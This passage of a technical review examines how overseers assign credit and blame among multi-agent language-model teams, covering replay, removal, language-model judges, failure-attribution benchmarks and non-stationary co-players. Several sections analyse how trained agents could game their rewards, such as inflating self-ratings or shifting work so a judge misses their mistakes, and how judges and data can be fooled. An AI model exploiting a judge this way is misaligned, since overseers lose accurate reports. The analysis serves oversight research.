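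The evidence that C3 saves computation is stronger. In the longer setting, C3 used 120 million training tokens, 37% fewer than MAPPO's 192 million. C3 generates two plans and eight solutions, a total of 10 messages, compared with 16 for eight separate runs. With three agents under the shorter limit, C3 also used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO.

### Removing an agent instead

A comparison that needs less compute leaves out one agent altogether. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Thinker that writes reasoning and a Solver that answers. The method, CCPO, credits the Thinker with the team's score minus the score the Solver gets when given only the problem. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver's reward combines the team's result with its own solo result.

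Suppose the Thinker writes plan 1 half the time and plan 2 the other half. The Solver succeeds 90% of the time with plan 1, 50% with plan 2 and 40% with no plan.

| | Success rate | Credit against the Thinker's usual plan | Credit against no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 90% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Plan 2 | 50% | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Chen and colleagues object that the last column measures the value of having a Thinker at all. It also depends on how the Solver behaves with a prompt that ordinary runs never produce. They prove that the resulting error, 0.3 for both plans here, is at most

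(range of the later agent's expected score) × (total variation distance between what it reads with the agent present and with it removed).

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It reaches its maximum of 1 if later agents read the message word for word and the agent never writes an empty message. More runs give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, so they cannot reduce the error.

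For training, Li and colleagues answer that the Solver's solo score, like COMA's baseline, does not depend on the action being credited, so subtracting it leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. In the table, plan 1 is ahead by 0.4 in both columns. Chen and colleagues agree that removal ranks the alternatives for a single message correctly. Their objection matters when an overseer compares credit between agents or takes plan 2's positive credit to mean that it was a good plan.

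They also measured the error on 150 problems with a three-agent team. Where the plan had a strong influence and the alternatives differed in value, the error averaged only +0.02, but its absolute value averaged 0.20. Some of that is sampling noise, since each estimate came from few runs. Removal therefore seems fair to the agent on average but an unreliable measure of its contribution to any one problem.

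In training, CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points across four models when both used GRPO, an algorithm that compares runs on the same problem. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, CCPO raised one model from 20% to 35% and lowered another from 57.5% to 45%. These were single training runs, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward, so gains of a point or two are weak evidence.

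*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies removal to a planner that hands subtasks to workers with search and coding tools. Its method, SHARP, is named after the Shapley value but does not average over groups of agents. It masks one worker's contribution at a time and credits that worker with the change in the team's score, which is a difference reward. The planner gets a scaled average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, so this part of its reward does not penalize harmful subtasks. Each agent's total reward also includes the team's result, at equal weight, and a small amount for valid tool calls.

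One of the paper's own examples illustrates Chen and colleagues' objection. With the search worker in place, the planner correctly answered 92%. With the worker masked, the planner noted that the tool's response had been hidden and guessed 85%. The planner would never encounter a hidden response in an ordinary run.

SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering tests, against 30.81 for MATPO, a similar planner-and-worker system trained on a shared reward. This comparison is more informative than the paper's headline gains of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over teams, because those gains are relative to averages of several baselines, and each average includes a system with no training. The share of worker calls that lowered the score fell from 5.48% in the untrained system to 4.40%.

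*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a real Shapley calculation could work. For each possible group of agents, the overseer replays the trace up to the first turn of an agent outside the group. From there, the agents in the group write new messages, while the others produce a default output. The paper reports no experiments.

The main argument for removal is that it takes less computation. With four alternatives and four continuations at each message, C3 needs 160 partial runs for a chain of ten agents, though the later ones are short. Removing each agent once needs at most ten runs. Computing credit for every worker still raised SHARP's time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, reports that Kimi K2.6 can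 coordinate up to 300 agents over 4,000 steps. At 16 continuations per step, C3 would need 64,000 partial runs to score one such job, so an overseer would have to choose which messages to check.

### Asking a language model to assign the credit

A language-model judge can assign credit without reruns. Li and colleagues test a version called SEPO, in which the Thinker and the Solver rate themselves and each other on a fixed scale. The ratings become a weight for each agent's share of responsibility. A program that checks the answer gives both agents a reward of +1 or −1, which the weights adjust slightly. If the Thinker's weight is 0.7 and its average weight over runs on that problem is 0.5, its reward becomes 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 1.04 after a correct answer and −1.04 after a wrong one.

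Keeping the adjustment small limits the damage a bad rating can do, but less than it seems. If every run on a problem succeeds, their rewards differ only by the ratings, and algorithms such as GRPO enlarge small differences by dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. An agent that can guess whether the answer is right could also gain by claiming more responsibility for successes and less for failures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can be noisy or open to exploitation. On MATH500, SEPO scored 1.4 points higher than the shared reward with one model and tied with it on another.

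Yang and colleagues would use a judge only to divide an agent's Shapley share among its messages. The judge labels each message +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it furthered that agent's overall contribution. If that contribution was harmful, the messages labelled +1 receive the most blame.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, treats both judges and critics as proxies for a causal measurement unless someone has calibrated them against one. To calibrate a judge by replay, an overseer could run continuations for a sample of messages and check whether the judge ranks those messages in the same order as replay does. If it does, the overseer could use the judge for the other messages, since it takes less compute. Chen and colleagues tested only a critic in this way, and its score of 0.29 is a reason to check judges too.

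### When the other agent belongs to someone else

In all these experiments, one overseer controlled the whole team. But Kimi K2.6 also comes with a preview of coordination between agents from different vendors, and in the loading dock example, B belongs to a rival company. A's trace contains the messages between them, but not B's private instructions, its memory of earlier dealings or the trucks waiting in its yard. If A's overseer sends B the same conversation again, B may be in a different state and may remember the first attempt. Running 16 continuations could also mean sending 16 requests for a real slot.

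Old logs alone cannot fill the gap. Suppose A sent B a polite request on half of all days and a firm one on the other half, choosing according to how busy B's yard was, which the log omits. B gave way every time. If a firm request would have worked every day, but a polite one only on the days A used it, firm requests are better by 0.5. If the reverse is true, they are worse by 0.5. The log would be identical either way. Zhang uses an example of this form to prove that, with hidden state, it may be impossible to tell from a text record even whether an action helped or hurt.

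People present the same difficulty because they can't unread a message. The overseer can instead send different messages to different people at random. The choice of message then doesn't depend on hidden circumstances, so the difference in average results estimates the message's effect. This estimate is an average over a population, and the overseer can infer little from it about one person in one conversation. The method also works best for opening messages, because few conversations have the same history after several turns.

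Another option is to train or prompt a model to imitate B and replay the run against that model. The overseer can reset the simulated B any number of times, and its replies can show how an agent like B tends to answer the recorded text. The noise formula applies to the simulation, but more runs don't reduce the gap between the simulation and B. Chen and colleagues' bound for removal also applies to this gap. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the transcript, the error in a message's value is at most the total variation distance between real and simulated transcripts.

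With a distance of 0.1, the values of two messages could each be wrong by 0.1 in opposite directions, which is enough to reverse a true difference of 0.15. A simulated co-player is riskier than removal in this respect, because removal's error is the same for every alternative. Training would also tend to favour messages that work on the simulation and fail on B. The overseer can limit this by comparing the simulation's answers with B's real ones, especially for the kinds of message that training has made more common.

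Even a perfect copy of B's current policy doesn't include what B will learn. C3 freezes every policy while it scores messages, then takes a new copy for the next round of training. Later credits therefore reflect any change in B, but no message gets credit or blame for causing that change. In the earlier example, B starts by always keeping to its slot, and its company retrains it after each run. A replay of the first run gives A one extra delivery for each round it takes. That is correct for B's policy at the time, but over five runs taking earns A 80 deliveries, while copying B's last move earns 150.

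To capture that difference, the overseer would have to replay B's training as well as its conversation with A. A simulated B could include a guess at how its company trains it, but the trace of one run contains no evidence about that training. The overseer would need records of how B behaved before and after earlier updates, and of what it experienced in between.

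## When the overseer cannot tell who caused the outcome

An overseer who cannot rerun the other agents has to judge from the evidence available from the run, which may be little more than the result. An employer who sees what a team produced, but not who did what, has the same problem. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists worked out how much such an employer can do.

### What a joint result can support

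*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) studies agents who divide all their output among themselves. Suppose there are n agents, and an agent that puts in effort e adds e to the output and reduces its own utility by e²/2. The group does best when everyone chooses e = 1. With equal shares, however, each agent receives only 1/n of what its effort adds, so it maximises e/n − e²/2 by choosing e = 1/n. Ten agents would each choose 0.1 and produce a total of 1 instead of 10.

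Unequal shares don't solve this. An agent chooses the efficient level of effort only if it receives everything that a little more effort would add, and the agents can't all receive that when their shares sum to the output. Holmström proved that no rule for dividing exactly what the team produces makes efficient effort an equilibrium. He proposed bringing in an outsider who can pay out more or less than the output, for instance by paying nobody when the team misses a target.

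An overseer who trains every agent on the full team score is already such an outsider, since scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Each agent is then rewarded for everything its effort adds, but its score also includes the noise from everyone else. The problem returns when the co-players belong to companies that divide real money. B's company keeps only part of what B's effort brings in, so it may train B to save fuel. An overseer who sees only the joint result can't tell B's reduced effort from A's mistakes.

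Holmström had already shown, in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), which further evidence is worth using when an employer pays a risk-averse agent. Let x be the result, y an extra signal and a the agent's effort. The signal is useless only if the joint probability of x and y splits as

f(x, y; a) = g(x; a) × h(x, y).

If an employer already knows x, a further signal y allows a better contract whenever it adds information about effort, however noisy it is, and not otherwise. In the dock, one such signal is the time A's truck left the yard. A weather report is another, even though A has no effect on the weather, because it shows how much of a bad day was due to the storm.

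The principle assumes that the employer knows how the signal depends on everything the agent might do. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent that divides its effort between work the employer can measure and work the employer can't. Strong rewards for the measured work can draw effort away from the rest. For example, an overseer who scores departure times may train A to send trucks out half-empty to keep to schedule.

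### Comparison with peers

The overseer can also use another dispatcher's result to judge A's effort. Suppose A's deliveries depend on its effort, on traffic that affects every dispatcher equally (variance 9) and on its own luck (variance 1). For a given level of effort, A's count has a variance of 10. Subtracting the count of a peer in the same traffic removes the shared part and leaves a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Without shared luck, the subtraction would double the variance from 1 to 2. Holmström's 1982 paper shows that, in general, peers' results are useful only for what they reveal about luck that the agents share.

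Scoring an agent against its peer also rewards it for harming that peer, as Lazear (1989) argued in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*. Suppose A's overseer scores it on its own deliveries minus B's. If B keeps to its own slot, A scores 4 − 0 = 4 by taking B's slot and 3 − 3 = 0 by keeping to its own. If B takes A's slot, A scores 0 by taking B's and −4 by keeping to its own.

When the overseer scores A by comparison with B, even the threat of retaliation no longer restrains A. If B copies A's last move, A ends up with 17 fewer deliveries after taking for ten rounds than after keeping. But A then has 13 deliveries and B has 9, so A's score on the comparison rises from 0 to 4, although both companies have fewer deliveries. The overseer can avoid this by comparing A with a peer that A cannot affect, such as a dispatcher at another dock in the same city. This isn't possible when the task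 is to beat the rival, as in some training of language models.

### People who know how it turned out

Human overseers also let outcomes bias their judgment of decisions. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to rate other people's decisions about medical treatment and gambles. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with heart surgery knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The patient survives in one version and dies in the other. The students knew everything the doctor had known, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the decision. They still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though those asked said that outcomes should not count. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment online and found the same effect.

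An overseer with this bias marks down A's careful plan whenever B drops the parcel. Outside the laboratory, the bias is hard to distinguish from sound inference, because an overseer often knows less than the policy did when it acted. When that happens, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision.

### Models that read the record

Language models can read a long trace much faster than people. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models can find the agent at fault. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams of language-model agents. For each failure, three experts named the agent most responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The labeling took them 84 hours. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone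 agreed.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, compared with about 21% for random guessing. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, it identified the right step in 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero. Results were better in aggregate. For the one hand-built team in the benchmark, every method picked out the agent that the experts blamed most often. A developer can use that to decide which agent to work on, but training needs a judgment on each run.

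The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this prevents reliable attribution in at least 21% of the cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, covers 220 failures in three systems and records inputs as well. One of the systems is a single agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. Three annotators first labeled the failures independently, then agreed on final labels through discussion. Before the discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

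*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revisits Who&When with newer models. In its method, a model maps how the steps depend on one another, then searches that map for the step whose correction would help most.

| Judge's material | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| TraceElephant, full trace | 65.9 | 30.3 |
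| TraceElephant, full trace and partial reruns | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Who&When, short logs, DCFA with its best model | not reported | 53.2 |
| Who&When, long logs, DCFA with its best model | not reported | 24.1 |

The judge also had the correct answer to the task or the test results in every row but the first, which averages runs with and without the answer. An overseer of open-ended work often has no such answer, and the 30.3% on full traces fell to 26.1% when the judge didn't have one. DCFA's 53.2% is for logs averaging about nine steps, and its 24.1% is for logs averaging 52.

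A judge may also find late mistakes more easily than early ones. In the TraceElephant tests on Magentic-One, a team of agents under a central planner, the judge found the decisive step 52% of the time when it fell in the last third of the run and 8% when it fell in the first third. A late mistake often leaves an error message or an obvious contradiction next to it. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that an early mistake can spread from agent to agent through later rounds until its origin is hard to see.

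These scores measure agreement with human readers, who may themselves be wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked judges against reruns instead. They restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and estimated its chance of success from each point. If V(hₜ) is that chance after step t, then

loss at step t = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ),

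and the losses over a failed run add up to the chance of success at the start. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, marked the first mistake in each run. For 66% of their labels, the chance of success did not fall at the marked step, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest loss. A human engineer did little better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 labels that the researchers tested. Restarting the agent at the point that the reruns recommended raised its expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a judge's label lowered it slightly.

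Some of those labels may still mark real mistakes. If an agent makes the same mistake every time, its chance of success is already low before the mistake and doesn't drop after it. The study also used single agents. It shows that a plausible reading of a trace can miss the turning point, but it doesn't measure how often judges of teams blame the wrong agent.

### Several answers to one question

Annotators agree closely on some tasks and much less on others. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people, with the help of a model's draft labels, reached an agreement of 0.91 on the critical step in one set of tasks and 0.67 in another. The annotators in *TrajAudit* (2026) reached 0.78. In 30 runs, they also corrected the step they had blamed and resumed the agent from there. According to the paper, such a test can support the claim that the step helped cause the failure, but can't establish that it was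 the only cause.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct attribution. For the study, three experts marked every step that contributed to a failure across 289 runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another regards both orders as acceptable. Several answers sampled from a model, taken together, matched the experts' range of views well, so the paper attributes the low scores on Who&When mostly to that benchmark's single-answer format. This explanation may be fair to the models being scored, but an overseer still has to turn the range of views into one correction for the policy.

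Part of the disagreement comes from what the judge holds fixed. Suppose A writes a wrong address in a delivery plan, B checks the plan and misses the error, and C drives to the wrong place. The benchmarks and methods above would blame three different agents:

| Rule | What later agents do in the comparison | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When: earliest mistake whose correction brings success | Act correctly | A |
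| TraceElephant: point after which nobody can recover | Anything they are able to do | B |
| Largest loss in the chance of success | Follow their current policies | A or B, depending on how good a checker B is |
| DCFA's score for correcting each step | Repeat what they did | C |

TraceElephant blames B because its rule holds a checker responsible for mistakes that the checker exists to catch. DCFA scores a step by correcting the run up to that point and leaving the rest as recorded. Taken literally, this blames C, whose recorded drive goes to the wrong address until somebody corrects C's own step. (A language model estimates the result, so in practice it may let C respond to the corrected plan.)

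Under the third rule, A's blame for the same error depends on how often B catches A's errors. Say A writes a wrong address in 10% of its plans. If B catches 80% of these, the job starts with a 98% chance of success. A's error lowers that to 80%, and B's miss then lowers it to zero, so A is blamed for 18 points and B for 80. If B catches only 20%, the chance starts at 92% and A's error lowers it to 20%, so A is blamed for 72 points and B for 20. None of the four rules allows for B learning, although B might stop checking after a long run of correct plans from A.

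A failure may also have no single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 596 failures in simulated airline and retail tasks, checking after each step whether the remaining correct actions could still produce the right result. A single step ended that possibility in only 66 of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions, and argues that only the participating agents as a group can be responsible for it. The six travellers who crowd onto the new road link are an example.

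### Rules for dividing blame

If several agents share responsibility, the overseer needs a rule for dividing it. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from the gap Δ between the best score the agents could have reached together and the score they can expect from their current policies. For any group S, they define

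Δ_S = (score if S switches to its best joint policy and the others keep theirs) − (current score).

They then list properties that a rule should have. Efficiency requires the blame to add up to Δ, while validity requires only that it not exceed Δ. Rationality requires that no group receive more blame than Δ_S, the amount it could have gained by itself. Performance monotonicity requires that an agent not receive more blame for switching to a policy that raises the team's score while the other agents' policies stay the same.

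Suppose three agents all idle, and the team loses a job worth 10. The total blame depends on the rule and on how many agents the job needed:

| Rule | One agent would have been enough | Two agents were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution: each agent's own Δ | 30 | 0 |
| Most blame that rationality allows | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 10 | 10 |
| Banzhaf index: plain average over groups of other agents | 7.5 | 15 |

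When the job needed two agents, no agent could have prevented the failure alone, so the first two rules blame nobody. The Shapley value is efficient but violates performance monotonicity. In a simple example, A can either prepare for a joint job or do a small job alone, while B idles. The small job scores 2 whatever B does. Preparing scores 0 if B idles and 10 if B works. A's Shapley blame is ½(2 − 0) + ½(10 − 10) = 1 if it prepares and ½(2 − 2) + ½(10 − 2) = 4 if it does the small job. An overseer who trains A to reduce this blame will therefore teach it to prepare even though B idles, and the team will score 0 instead of 2.

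Marginal contribution favors the small job instead, since it assigns a blame of 2 to preparing and 0 to the small job. This is the right choice as long as B's policy stays fixed. But preparing is better if B's company would train B to work once A is ready, so choosing between these rules partly requires guessing how B will change.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose another rule that avoids such perverse incentives but leaves some of the loss unexplained. They also consider an overseer who knows the agents' policies only roughly. Their standard for this case is that uncertainty should never raise an agent's blame. It is named after the jurist Blackstone, who preferred letting the guilty escape to punishing the innocent. In their experiments, rules that assign more total blame were typically less robust to such uncertainty.

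### Effects that pass through other agents

An overseer may want to know how an action caused its effect as well as how large the effect was. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* gives an example in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient for sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Of that effect, 45.6% passes through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% through the patient's condition.

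The two parts would not always add up to the total effect if we measured the second part by changing the action and freezing everyone's later actions. In the earlier job, which scores 10 when A works and 8 when A idles and B covers for it, idling has a total effect of −2. If B's actions stay as recorded, idling lowers the score to 0, an effect of −10. If A works and B covers anyway, the duplicated effort might lower the score to 9, an effect of −1. These two effects add up to −11 rather than −2.

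The paper's formula measures the second part after the other agents have already responded:

total effect = effect through the agents − effect of undoing the action's influence on the environment, given their responses.

Here the first term is 9 − 10 = −1. Undoing A's idling while B still covers raises the score from 8 to 9, so the second term is 1, and −1 − 1 = −2. The split lets an overseer separate the damage A did directly from the damage or repair that came through B. It requires strong assumptions about how chance affects the run, because two models can fit all the observed data and still imply different answers about what would have happened in one particular run.

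### From a wrong attribution to a changed policy

Suppose A chooses between a careful and a hasty plan, each with probability 50%. It writes a careful plan, B misreads it, and the judge blames A, which gives the careful plan an advantage of −1. Let a parameter θ set the probability of a careful plan at 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, the gradient of the log probability of a careful plan is 0.5. With a step size of 0.4, θ falls from 0 to −0.2, and A will write careful plans 45% of the time.

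Random errors of this kind cancel out over many runs. Suppose A actually causes a failure in 10% of runs with careful plans and 30% with hasty ones. A judge that is wrong in a random 30% of runs will blame A in 34% of careful runs and 42% of hasty ones. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, so the overseer needs about ten times as many runs to measure it equally well, but training still favours careful plans. This holds as long as the judge is right more than half the time and its errors don't depend on what A did.

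The judge's errors are worse when they depend on A's behaviour, because A can learn to exploit them. Suppose A can either finish a job itself or plan loosely and leave the last step to B. If A finishes the job, its own late mistakes cause a visible failure in 10% of runs. If it leaves the last step to B, A's early mistakes cause a failure in 30%. Suppose also that the judge traces 52% of the late mistakes and 8% of the early ones back to A. These figures are borrowed from the rates at which the TraceElephant judge found the right step in Magentic-One. A then gets the blame in 5.2% of runs when it finishes the job and 2.4% when it leaves the last step to B. Training A to avoid blame therefore teaches it to leave the last step to B, and more runs make that preference more certain, even though the team fails three times as often.

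Outcome bias can produce either kind of error. If B drops parcels at random, marking A down for the dropped parcels adds noise to A's feedback. But if A can choose which jobs reach B, it can learn to avoid sending B jobs that are likely to go wrong after the handover, or to seek out partners whose good results make A's own plans look sound.

The overseer could plant known mistakes early and late in some runs, measure how often the judge catches each kind, and divide the blame each kind receives by its catch rate. In the example, this recovers the true rates of 10% for late mistakes (5.2%/0.52) and 30% for early ones (2.4%/0.08). But each early mistake the judge catches then counts 12.5 times, which brings back much of the noise. The catch rates also stay accurate only until the policy learns to make early mistakes that the judge catches even less often.

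Adding the team's result to A's score is simpler. If each failed job takes a further 1 off the score, A averages −0.152 when it finishes the job and −0.324 when it leaves the last step to B, so it scores higher by finishing. SHARP, the planner-and-worker method in the previous section, also combines individual credit with the team's result. The shared result is a noisy measure of what A did, but A can't improve it by shifting the blame.

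But if B belongs to another company, A's overseer may see only A's half of the result. B's company may also be training B on verdicts from a similar judge. If so, B gets blamed for A's early mistakes and learns to refuse the last step or pass it back.

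## When the other agents change during training and after it

If B learns to refuse the last step of each job, A's scores fall even though A behaves as before. This is an example of non-stationarity, because B is part of A's environment and B has changed. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues treat non-stationarity as the difference between learning among other agents and learning alone, where a learner only has to find one fixed strategy.

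### Why the environment shifts

Let T(s′ | s, a_A, a_B) be the probability that the situation changes from s to s′ when A and B take the actions a_A and a_B. A chooses only its own action, so the probabilities it experiences are averages over B's policy π_B:

T_A(s′ | s, a_A) = Σ π_B(a_B | s) × T(s′ | s, a_A, a_B),

where the sum runs over B's possible actions. A's expected score for an action is the same kind of average. The rules of the dock, T, may stay the same for years, but A's experience of them changes when π_B does.

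*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that A's expected return can therefore change while its own policy stays the same, and that the usual convergence proofs for single-learner algorithms no longer apply. Algorithms that ignore the problem can still do well enough in practice, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They can also cycle, as in the repeated rock-paper-scissors example from *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, and the first then has to change again.

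B's policy can change independently of A, for instance because B's company retrains it after fuel prices rise. A should get neither credit nor blame for this kind of change, because it would have happened whatever A did. B's policy can also change in reaction to A, as when B's company trains it on runs in which A took B's slot. That change is an effect of A's behaviour and belongs in A's score. A can also meet a different agent after training, when A's company moves it to another dock. The overseer has to prepare A for this in advance, because the corrections have often stopped by then.

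*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes joint learning as a chain in which each agent computes its next policy from experience with the current ones. A's current policy therefore helps determine B's next policy, even without deliberate opponent shaping.

### Comparing scores from different weeks

Suppose B keeps to its slot in 90% of rounds in week 1 and 20% in week 2. A's average score per round is then:

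| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| A takes | 3.7 | 1.6 |

If A keeps in week 1 and takes in week 2, its score falls from 2.7 to 1.6, and an overseer who compares the weeks will penalise taking. If A takes in week 1 and keeps in week 2, its score falls from 3.7 to 0.6, and the overseer will penalise keeping. In both cases, the overseer attributes the effect of B's change to the action A took in week 2.

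Training on stored experience can have the same effect. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022) notes that old data reflects the other agents' old policies, which affects every algorithm that learns from past experience. Suppose A has stored 100 rounds from each week, and it chose taking in 10 rounds of week 1 and 90 rounds of week 2, and keeping in the rest. Taking then averages 1.81 and keeping averages 2.49, so taking looks worse by 0.68 even though it earned 1 more than keeping in each week.

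The overseer can avoid this error by comparing actions only within the same week. Taking then earns 1 more in each comparison, which is the right answer for A's deliveries if B changed for its own reasons. But B might instead be reacting to A, keeping 90% of the time when A habitually keeps and 20% when A habitually takes. Habitual keeping then earns 2.7 a round and habitual taking earns 1.6. The comparison within a week still favours taking, because it holds B's policy for that week fixed. Comparing a week of keeping with a week of taking now correctly shows that keeping earns more.

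To find out which case applies, the overseer could switch A between the two habits in a random order, keeping each habit long enough for B to respond, and check whether B's behaviour changes with A's habit. This would take many months if B's company retrains it only once a month.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms by how they deal with a changing opponent. Some ignore the change and treat it as random fluctuation. Others discard old experience, assume that the opponent follows a known pattern, learn a model of the opponent, or account for the fact that the opponent may be modelling them too.

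An overseer can easily discount old scores, but this makes its estimates noisier. Suppose it keeps a running estimate of an action's score and moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new score. Ten scores after B changes, the scores from before the change still have a total weight of (1 − α)¹⁰, which is 35% for α = 0.1 and 0.1% for α = 0.5. But if B is stable, the estimate is as precise as an average of 19 scores for α = 0.1 and only three for α = 0.5.

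### What stored judgements can support

A record showing that A took, B kept and A earned 4 remains true after B changes. Only A's average score over B's actions goes out of date. An overseer who has logged both agents' actions can recalculate that average from the old scores and B's new rate of keeping. This requires scores for every combination of actions that matters, and agents that have settled into a routine may never have tried some of those combinations.

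Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which combinations a stored set of preferences needs. Their data consists of pairs of recorded runs with one label per agent, showing which run was better for that agent. If Rᵢ(τ) is agent i's total score in run τ, the label favours τ over τ′ with probability

exp(Rᵢ(τ)) / [exp(Rᵢ(τ)) + exp(Rᵢ(τ′))],

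so a larger difference in score makes the label more reliable. The aim is to find an equilibrium, known in full as a Nash equilibrium. The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies is from one. It adds up what each agent could gain by switching to its best reply while the others keep their policies.

For a single agent, data that covers the best policy is enough to learn that policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that data covering only the equilibrium is not enough for several agents. Their counterexample uses two games in which one player tries to raise the score and the other tries to lower it:

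| | Game 1: lowering player goes left | Game 1: goes right | Game 2: goes left | Game 2: goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising player goes up | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Raising player goes down | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium is up and left in Game 1, and down and right in Game 2. If the data contains only those two combinations, no amount of it can show which game the players are in, because each combination scores 0.5 in both games. For any pair of policies, the Nash gaps in the two games add up to 1, so the gap must be at least 0.5 in one of them.

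The data is sufficient if it also covers every unilateral deviation, in which one agent departs from the equilibrium while the others follow it. In a single round with five agents and ten actions each, the data must cover 46 combinations of actions instead of 100,000. The proof assumes that scores and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of the situation and the agents' actions. It shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but the one it uses would take too long to run in practice.

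An equilibrium can still be a poor result, as in a single round at the dock, where both agents take. To meet the condition, the data must then include rounds in which both take and rounds in which only one takes, but it need not include any in which both keep, the outcome that earns each company 3.

Zhang and colleagues tested a faster method on four kinds of data. They trained the expert teams fully and stopped training the weaker agents early. They generated the preference labels from the true scores, so no people took part. In the Reference task, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only the other agent knows. In Overcooked, two agents work in a shared kitchen.

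| Runs in the data | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parts expert teams, experts with one weaker agent, weaker teams and random teams | −18.89 | 238.89 |
| Half expert teams, a quarter experts with one weaker agent, a quarter random teams | −18.80 | 221.80 |
| Three quarters expert teams, a quarter random teams | −18.80 | 35.26 |
| Expert teams only | −28.97 | 3.36 |

Agents trained on expert runs alone did badly on both tasks, because a reward model learns little from comparing runs that are all about equally good. Random runs were enough in Reference, so only the Overcooked results support using unilateral deviations in particular. In a third task, the choice of data made almost no difference. In a fourth, a chase that required precise movement, the share of expert runs mattered more than variety. Even with the most varied data, agents scored 0 in Overcooked unless the method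 penalised actions that were rare in the data, which suggests that the learned scores were unreliable for those actions.

Some of the stored judgements may also be wrong. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where an attacker can alter a fraction ε of the data in any way. If the original data covers all policies well, the paper's method bounds the Nash gap by an amount that grows almost in proportion to ε. If the data covers only the equilibrium and deviations from it by a single agent, the bound grows with √ε. For ε = 1%, √ε is 10%, so a little corruption can increase the error much more when the data covers fewer policies. Collecting more data doesn't remove the error caused by corruption.

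Both methods would take too long to run, so Nika and colleagues give a faster one for a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan where no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. The error still grows with √ε.

The analysis allows any kind of error, so a judgement that relied on a forecast of B's reaction could count as corrupted once B has changed. But ε, the fraction of corrupted judgements, must be below one half, and if B's company retrains B often, most of an overseer's old forecasts may be wrong.

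### Feedback that depends on the current policy

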